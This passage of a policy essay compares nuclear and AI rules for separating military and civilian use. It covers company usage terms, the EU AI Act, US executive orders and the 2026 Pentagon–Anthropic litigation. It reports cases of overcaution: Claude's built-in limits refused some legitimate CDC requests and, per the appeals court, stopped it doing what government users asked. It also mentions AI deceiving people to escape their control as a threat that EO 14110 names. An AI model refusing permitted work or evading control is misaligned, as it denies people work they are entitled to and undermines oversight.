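Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Energy Secretary to start designating AI data centres at Energy Department sites, or run in coordination with them, as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. The department must also approve privately funded reactors on its land to power AI and meet other needs, with the first running within 30 months, by late November 2027. It must set aside at least 20 tonnes of enriched uranium for such projects. The order also requires the Army to regulate its own reactor at a domestic base and have it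 running by 30 September 2028.

This does not obviously fit with Trump's finding on research reactors, because a private reactor that sells power to a data centre looks like a commercial power station, even if it is on government land and the data centre counts as a defence facility.

In the third order, 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the NRC, the civilian regulator, to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested. On that route, the NRC may examine only the risks that come with the new use, not those the other department has already dealt with. Trump also ordered cuts to the staff and functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert body that had warned about Fermi 1 in 1956.

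Ponangi and Lutz describe who approves several of the current projects. The division does not follow military and civilian use very closely:

| Reactor | Purpose | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar | Electricity for sale and tritium for warheads | NRC |
| Eielson Air Force Base microreactor | Power for a military base | NRC |
| Project Pele | Mobile reactor for the armed forces | Energy Department |
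| Janus | Power for military bases, perhaps also the public grid | Army |
| Reactor Pilot Program | Tests of private companies' designs | Energy Department |

### What the pilot programme achieved

In August 2025 the Energy Department said it would work to authorise 11 projects from ten companies by the July deadline. Ponangi and Lutz call this pace and scale unprecedented for the department.

The department met Trump's goal of having three reactors achieve a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that reactors from Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy did so in June, and one from Aalo Atomics on 4 July. At least seven of the original 11 projects had therefore not achieved a chain reaction by the deadline.

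At least three of the four tests were "zero-power" experiments, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat, so they show little about how a reactor would perform over years at full power. Although Trump had asked for reactors outside the national laboratories, at least three of the tests took place at Idaho National Laboratory. *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Deployable Energy's was one of them. In *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) accept that the department reached its goal but expect the hard part to come next.

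### Speed against independent review

Supporters of the orders can argue that the NRC has been slow. According to order 14300, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, while Aalo says it went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. The Energy Department has also long had the legal authority to run research reactors without an NRC licence. It has done so in Idaho and Tennessee, and has its own rules on safety analysis and quality. For a small experiment at a remote federal laboratory, using this authority seems a reasonable way to find out whether a design works.

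Just Security argues that the orders could recreate the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, and cites reports that the Energy Department secretly rewrote many of its safety and security directives. The text of order 14301 supports the concern about a conflict of interest. For each application, the Energy Secretary must set up a team to help the applicant. The team includes officials with the power to approve or oppose the application, and its members report directly to the Secretary, who has to meet the President's deadline.

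Liability is another problem. Just Security warns that the government would cover the contractor running an Energy Department reactor, while the technology company using the reactor's power would fall outside the federal nuclear liability system. After an accident, courts would have to work out what that company owed.

The critics' case is strongest for designs that the Energy Department reviews first and the NRC then licenses. If the department missed a flaw in a test reactor, the NRC's faster procedure would discourage the commission from re-examining the question before companies built dozens of copies. Public hearings might not catch the flaw either, because Trump also told the NRC to streamline them.

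According to Just Security, defenders of the orders also use a version of the race argument, saying that falling behind China in AI is more dangerous than the risks the new policies create. During the Cold War, few people could have made this argument about a power station. Now the government treats electricity for AI as a defence need, and it has loosened the civilian rules at the same time. That supports the view that strict rules survived the Cold War because power stations mattered little to the arms race. It is far from proof, since Trump also blamed the NRC for high costs and excessive caution, and wanted more nuclear power for ordinary industry.

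### An exemption that attracts civilian projects

Congress exempted the government's nuclear plants from licensing when they mainly made weapons or did research. The Energy Department later offered to use the same authority for private designs, and within three months ten companies had projects in the programme. The department praises this route as a way to build new designs "for demonstration", although Trump's legal finding depends on the designs being research. A national-security exemption for AI could also attract developers by letting them avoid civilian rules.

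Such an exemption can therefore weaken civilian rules without anyone repealing them. A company can use it and still enter the commercial market, because it can test a reactor under the Energy Department and then take the NRC's faster route. As the NRC relies more on the department's review, civilian reactors are increasingly held to the exempt standard.

So far the exempt route has not replaced the civilian one. The Air Force chose NRC licensing for its reactor at Eielson even though the President could have authorised it without a licence. In September 2026 a project at Clinch River, Tennessee, received the first American construction permit for a small modular reactor (Rowe, 2026, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*). Companies in the pilot programme will generally also need an NRC licence to sell electricity to the public.

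## Early lines between civilian and military AI, 2018 to 2024

Companies drew the first lines between civilian and military AI in the terms they set for their customers. These terms were not laws, and a company could change them quickly. In 2023 and 2024, European and American officials added their own rules. Companies and officials both had to decide whether a rule should depend on who uses an AI model, what they use it for, or what the model can do.

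### Google leaves Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to promise never to build "warfare technology", according to The Quint. Dozens of workers resigned, Fortune (2018) reported, and Google decided not to renew its contract, which ran out in 2019. The Pentagon continued the programme with other companies.

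That June, Google published AI principles that fell well short of the petition's demands. The company said it would not make weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that broke international norms. But it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

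The word "principal" in Google's pledge left as much room for argument as "primarily" did in the 1958 law that divided American space work. Software that spots a truck in drone footage could help rescuers reach the driver or help a drone crew kill him, and nobody can tell from the software which purpose is the principal one. Google planned to consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something for one customer, but it did not explain how much this would matter. The pledge, which Google kept until 2025, therefore gave little guidance on frontier models.

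### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta loosen their terms

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned any activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reports that the new policy barred customers from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. A spokesman said OpenAI wanted to allow some national-security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

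Under its literal wording, OpenAI's old policy prohibited an army clerk from using ChatGPT to process a purchase order. The new policy allowed that but still prohibited anyone, soldier or civilian, from using it to design a weapon. The change may have made less difference in practice. OpenAI had earlier declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that American military personnel were already using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork.

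Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that a ban limited to weapons leaves room for the command systems that weapons depend on. She is right that there is little distinction between weapons and these systems. Although a language model can't fire a missile, it can help officers sort through intelligence reports and choose its target.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had no blanket ban on military customers, but it forbade customers to design, market, help distribute or use weapons. A clause about tracking people also forbade "battlefield management applications". Both bans remained in the *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, but a new clause let Anthropic agree to different terms with certain government customers, only if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

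Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions of this kind. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of military activities. They still could not use it to design or use weapons, spread disinformation, censor people or carry out malicious cyber operations. These limits later contributed to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

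Anthropic also restricted the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, its own rating for models without seriously dangerous abilities. If Anthropic trained a more dangerous model, the exceptions would not automatically apply to it, even for an agency with the right legal authority and an approved purpose.

Meta's ban was the broadest of the three. The *Use Policy* for its Llama 3 models prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". But in November 2024 Meta offered Llama to American defence and security agencies and their contractors. Meta's president of global affairs wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and that Scale AI was adapting it for national-security teams, for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses.

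Zena Assaad of the Australian National University thought that letting US military agencies use Llama appeared to violate Meta's policy (Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*). Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* calls it an exception to the policy, which fits better with what Meta did next. Meta kept its ban on military use, with the same wording in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, but exempted American agencies and their suppliers, so an American officer could use Llama to plan an operation and a Chinese officer could not.

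Meta had no good way to enforce the difference. It publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had already used Llama 2 to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. According to GZERO Media's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, they intended it for intelligence analysis, strategic planning and command decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep their weights private and give customers access over a network, so they can at least cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

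### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which is a finished product built around one or more models.

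Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act currently excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so a private contractor's targeting software is as exempt as an army's own. It also covers a system that nobody has put on the EU market, if people in the EU use its results only for those purposes. For example, American officers could run such a system in the United States and send its results to a base in Germany.

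Congress gave no reason for exempting bomb plants in 1954, but the European Union (2024) gives several for the AI Act's military and national-security exemptions in Recital 24, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. The reasons are that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force, and that national-security work has its own operational needs and national rules. Only the reference to operational needs resembles the race argument.

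According to Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled the exclusion in the final stages of the talks. This timing suggests that governments may have made it a condition of accepting the rest of the law, in which case it helped make civilian rules acceptable. However, the stated reasons for it mostly concern how power is divided between the EU and its member states. Europe also had few frontier developers to hold back, so its experience is weak evidence of how a country leading in AI would behave.

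Under Recital 24, if a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act covers the system and the company must make it comply. An army's use of that system for defence is still exempt, and so is its use of a system sold only for civilian purposes. But if someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to the system, and that user must bring it into compliance if it doesn't comply already.

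Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, writes in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. Recital 24 does address them, but he has a point, because a recital only helps courts interpret a law and creates no duties. The articles contain little about dual use beyond the word "exclusively".

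The hardest cases may lie outside the military. The Act exempts national security but not ordinary public security, which includes most police work. Verfassungsblog points out that the two are difficult to tell apart, and that a court could still narrow the exclusion to match earlier EU case law. A government that wanted to keep a surveillance system outside the Act would have a reason to call it a national-security system.

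### Whether a military customer exempts the model

The exclusion covers AI "systems" and does not mention models. The drafters evidently knew how to exempt models, because elsewhere in the same article they exempted "AI systems or AI models" made solely for scientific research. They also named both when they exempted development work before a product reaches the market.

The European Union's *Article 2* (2024) also applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the accompanying definitions, a company does this when it first makes the model available there, and a later sale to an army does not reverse it. The most natural reading is that a developer with civilian customers in Europe keeps all its duties for that model, however many armed forces also use it.

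This conclusion rests mainly on the wording, because commentators have written more about systems than about models. For instance, Constantino and van der Linden, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, discuss military purposes in a chapter about exempt systems. A government that disagreed could rely on another sentence in Article 2(3), which preserves member states' powers over national security. It might argue that a duty on the developer interfered with a model its forces needed. That argument would be stronger against an order to withdraw the model than against a request for documents.

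A defence ministry that trains a model only for its own use and never supplies it to anyone has placed nothing on the market. If a company trains a model and sells it only to the ministry, the case is less clear, because the company has supplied the model commercially but its only use is military.

### One model in three tools

Suppose an American company sells a frontier model throughout the EU. A software firm builds it into a tool that schedules hospital appointments, a second firm uses it to plan an army's deliveries of fuel and spare parts, and a third uses it to suggest artillery targets.

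The American company must write technical documentation for the model and give the three firms the information they need to build on it. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Because a frontier model is large enough to count as a "systemic risk", the company must also test it for serious dangers, reduce any it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

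The hospital tool falls under the Act, but the firm's duties depend on what the tool does. A tool that only books appointments is probably not high-risk. If patients talk to it, the firm must make sure they know it is a machine. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that such transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. If the tool also decides which emergency patients doctors see first, it is high-risk. The firm would then have to manage the risks, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* would also require a public hospital to assess the effects on people's rights before using the tool.

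The high-risk duties are not yet in force. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For a triage tool, they now begin on 2 December 2027.

| Who | Activity | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Sells the model to all three firms | All the duties for a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
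| Hospital software firm | Sells the scheduling tool | Transparency if patients talk to it; high-risk duties if it ranks emergency patients |
| Public hospital | Uses the scheduling tool | Assessment of effects on rights if the tool is high-risk |
| Logistics firm | Sells its tool only to the army | None for the tool |
| Targeting firm | Sells its tool only to the army | None for the tool |
| Army | Uses both military tools | None |

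If the logistics firm also sold its tool to supermarkets, the tool would no longer be excluded from the Act. The firm would take on few duties, though, because software that plans lorry routes is not usually high-risk. The army could go on using the tool as before.

The targeting tool would be harder to make compliant. If police borrowed it to find suspects in a crowd, they would be using it for law enforcement, so the Act would apply. Compliance might be impossible, because the Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places.

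The developer's duties also affect the two exempt tools. If tests show that the model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, and the developer retrains it to refuse, the army's tools will run on the retrained model unless the developer makes a separate version for military customers. In this respect a general-purpose model is like a uranium enrichment plant, where a civilian rule would also have affected bomb production.

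The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) similarly warns that military exclusions are porous at best when a technology is dual-use, and that civilian rules can affect defence by shaping the market armed forces buy from. This supports the claim that a legal exemption cannot fully separate military AI from civilian rules. The effect on armed forces depends on the rule. For example, an army loses nothing when its supplier publishes a summary of training data.

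### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Countries that join promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from companies' AI by other means.

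The treaty excludes national defence entirely. A country also need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human-rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. An intelligence agency can therefore be exempt from the treaty but still bound by other human-rights obligations.

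Both exclusions depend on the purpose of an activity, and the treaty sets no special duties for general-purpose models. A country could probably comply whether it regulated a developer that also supplied its army or left that developer almost unregulated.

### The American rules of 2023 and 2024

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Its main category was the "dual-use foundation model", defined as a model trained on broad data, mostly without human labelling, that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and could be used for a wide range of tasks. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

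The order gave three examples of such threats. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of computer systems, or it might deceive people to escape their control.

The order defined "dual-use" by the danger a model posed, so a model with no military customers could qualify. A model still qualified if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous abilities. This was sensible, since a user who obtained the weights could often train the safeguards away.

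Companies that developed these models had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. Officials could not know in advance which models would be dangerous, so they temporarily based the reporting threshold on the amount of computing used in training. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

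Owners also had to report any computing cluster in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would need 1,000,000 seconds (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰), or about eleven and a half days, to reach the reporting threshold for a model, which was 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical capacity, so they would need several weeks.

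A developer could not avoid these reports by selling its model to the Pentagon. But the order did not require a licence, and the reports gave officials no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. This was a much lighter rule than the one a utility faced when it wanted to build a reactor.

The order treated the government's own use of AI differently. It made the Defense Department responsible for trying out AI in the cyber-defence of "national security systems", the government computer systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. It gave the Department of Homeland Security the same responsibility for other government systems. The order also called for a separate memorandum on AI in national-security work.

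On 24 October 2024, Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), which fulfilled this part of the order (R Street Institute, *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*). The memorandum was nearly 40 pages long (CSIS, *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*). It encouraged agencies to use AI more in national-security systems while protecting civil liberties (Benton Institute, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*).

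The limits were in a companion framework, which prohibited some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required extra checks on others that could seriously harm people. These limits applied to government agencies, not to the companies that trained the models.

However, the memorandum also gave a civilian body, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the job of testing frontier models for dangers if their developers agreed. Because the armed forces would often use versions of the same models, civilian testers could find a fault before it reached a military system. The institute could only report what it found, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission never had a comparable role at the nuclear weapons plants.

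President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The memorandum lasted until June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it. The rules for companies therefore ended about 17 months before the rules for defence and intelligence agencies. Treating military work separately may make civilian rules easier to accept, but it did not keep these rules in place. Their repeal is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the separation was incomplete. A company that supplied the Pentagon still had to report its models like any other developer.

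### User, purpose or model

OpenAI's original ban, at least as it applied to armed forces, depended on who the user was, as did Meta's exception for American agencies and the limits in Memorandum 25. A company that controls access to its model can enforce such a rule fairly easily, because it usually knows who its customers are. Meta could not, since anyone could download Llama.

Google's pledge, OpenAI's revised policy and Anthropic's weapons ban depended on purpose, as do the military exclusions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention. These rules allow an army to use AI for payroll but forbid a private company to design a bomb with it. That distinction is closer to what most people care about, but it is harder to enforce, because a request to plan the quickest route for a convoy looks much the same whether the lorries carry food or ammunition. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions combined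 all three tests by requiring a chosen agency, an approved purpose and a model below a certain level of danger.

Executive Order 14110's reporting rules and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the model, so a regulator can apply them without knowing who the customers are or what they are doing. This makes them the best suited to dangers that come from the model itself. They also apply when the same model is supplied to an army. Neither set of rules conflicted directly with military work in 2023 or 2024, but neither was a severe test, because the American rules required only reports and the European duties did not apply until August 2025.

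## Commercial AI models in military service, 2024 to 2026

The American military uses its own models for some weapons, but for intelligence analysis, planning and office work it increasingly uses versions of the models that companies sell to the public. A civilian rule on frontier models could therefore affect the armed forces too. In 2026 this reliance led to a court fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides what the military may do with one of the company's models.

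### The 2025 contracts

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a military variant that accepts some requests the commercial version refuses. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

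That summer the Pentagon's AI office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers: OpenAI in June, then Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI in July. The maximum total of $800 million was small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were putting into American AI. The government owned the early bomb plants, but it is one of many customers for frontier models, and most of the money for training them comes from elsewhere.

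Security approval could take much longer than signing a contract. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. In June 2025 they also approved Claude for use with sensitive unclassified data. In August Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI. Google's Gemini was the first model available. Officials expected Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to follow soon, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

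### A thirty-day deadline

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. Its head, Pete Hegseth, described military AI as a race driven by commercial innovation and wrote that the military could not work with models that were "months or years old". He ordered the AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion in future purchases.

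One of Hegseth's seven priority projects was to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help manage battles from campaign planning to strikes. He also applied the race argument to the military's own safety checks, writing that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want.

Because the deadline runs from public release, the military's timing depends on the commercial release schedule. If a civilian regulator held up a release for three months, the Pentagon could meet its deadline and still get the model three months late. It could avoid this by getting the model before the public did, which the strategy does not forbid. A delay in training would be harder to avoid, because the new model would not exist yet.

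The Pentagon's own procedures have so far taken longer than 30 days. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, nearly nine months after officials said the two would soon follow Gemini. ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A civilian safety review lasting a few weeks could have run alongside those tests without delaying military access, though updates to an approved product may be quicker.

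Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services by 8 July. Suppliers would then no longer be able to forbid lawful military uses.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were much looser than those it had offered government customers in 2024. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision. The prohibitions were contractual, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

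The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating Claude's place on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI could be used on Americans in ways lawmakers had not foreseen, so a use could be legal and still dangerous. He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

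The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to add its own prohibitions, because Congress and the courts decide what is lawful and commanders answer for what they do within the law. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. A commander could hardly do that during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), objecting to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

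On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

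Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but allowed up to six months for agencies that needed time to change, like the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to that work. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

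Other agencies moved faster. The Treasury stopped using Claude within a week, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that is responsible for nuclear weapons and succeeded the Cold War weapons complex, had been using Claude, a commercial model that anyone could buy in some form. It told its teams to pause work that involved the model.

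### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| Court | What Anthropic challenged | Early ruling | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California | The designation under a 2010 law, and the wider bans Trump and Hegseth announced | 26 March: suspended them | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims |
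| Court of appeals in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law | 8 April: refused to suspend it | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do so. Once the company has delivered a model, it cannot see, alter or switch off that copy. It can only train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

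Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential. On 4 March, just after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement. From April, officials discussed how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had already begun to deploy it. Lin nevertheless accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

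The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to officials. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the prospect of judges managing military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order a victory for military readiness.

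In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two of the majority's reasons: Anthropic trains limits into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions about AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

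The two courts' concerns differed partly in timing. Lin focused on whether Anthropic could interfere with a copy of Claude after delivery. Katsas gave weight to the behaviour that Anthropic builds in before delivery, which the military receives along with the model's abilities. The D.C. Circuit had also noted in April, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the Pentagon relies on Anthropic for regular updates. Without them, an army could keep using an old copy of Claude indefinitely, but it would soon fall behind its rivals.

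In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, whose built-in limits led it to refuse some of the agency's requests. A filter that blocks a stranger's questions about a dangerous virus can also block those of an official whose job is to study it. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of bad faith.

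On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling against the wider bans still stands.

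### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November, reports that the Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven grew out of the drone-footage programme that Google left in 2019, and the software company Palantir now supplies it. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the strikes, and the military's leaders labelled Claude a security risk soon afterwards.

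Claude's role there is not publicly known. A language model in such a system could summarise reports, suggest targets or draft routine messages, and the danger of a mistake would differ greatly between these tasks. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military said humans made the final decisions.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. That is consistent with the evidence in the California case that Anthropic cannot see the military's requests.

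The war therefore offers only limited evidence about shared models. It suggests that a commercial model had become part of a system for fighting a war, although Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare may never have applied, since people were making the final decisions. It also shows that a supplier's rules are poor evidence of how its model is used after delivery. Anthropic could prohibit a use by contract, but it had to trust the military to comply and to report any breach.

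### Could the Pentagon simply change supplier?

The Anthropic dispute might show that limits on a shared model inevitably conflict with military demands. Anthropic kept only two prohibitions, and the government still threatened to take control of its product, tried to cut off its business with defence contractors and spent most of a year in court. A civilian regulator that wanted safeguards in every frontier model might face similar resistance, however many exemptions it offered for military use.

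Hegseth's remark about other suppliers supports a different interpretation, in which the dispute was with one seller and the military resolved it within months by buying from others. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. By the end of August, just before the deadline for removing Claude, GenAI.mil had ChatGPT and Grok as well as Gemini.

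The change may not have been so easy. The ChatGPT and Grok versions on GenAI.mil are approved only for unclassified work. The Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT there mainly for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. These uses don't show whether another model could do whatever Claude did in Maven. The May agreements are more relevant, but after an agreement is signed, the model must still be tested and installed on a classified network.

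Trade associations told the California court that their members faced terminated contracts and had to re-engineer the products they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners was able to replace Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. But officials' interest in Mythos suggests that the best models are not always interchangeable, and that a government may want one company's model enough to keep talking to a supplier it has banned.

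Both interpretations are partly right, because the Pentagon can escape one company's limits far more easily than limits on the whole industry. Having several AI suppliers, like the Air Force's mix of rockets after *Challenger*, protects it if one company refuses a contract term, goes bankrupt or produces a bad model. But changing supplier would not help if Congress limited how all American companies train frontier models, because the Pentagon's replacements for Claude are also American frontier models trained for civilian customers.

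Competition also makes voluntary limits hard to maintain. When Anthropic refused two uses, it risked losing billions of dollars in revenue, by its own estimate, and its rivals gained a chance to sell to the Pentagon. A company that expects others to accept "all lawful uses" has a strong reason to do the same. A law that applied to every supplier would remove this disadvantage, at least among American companies.

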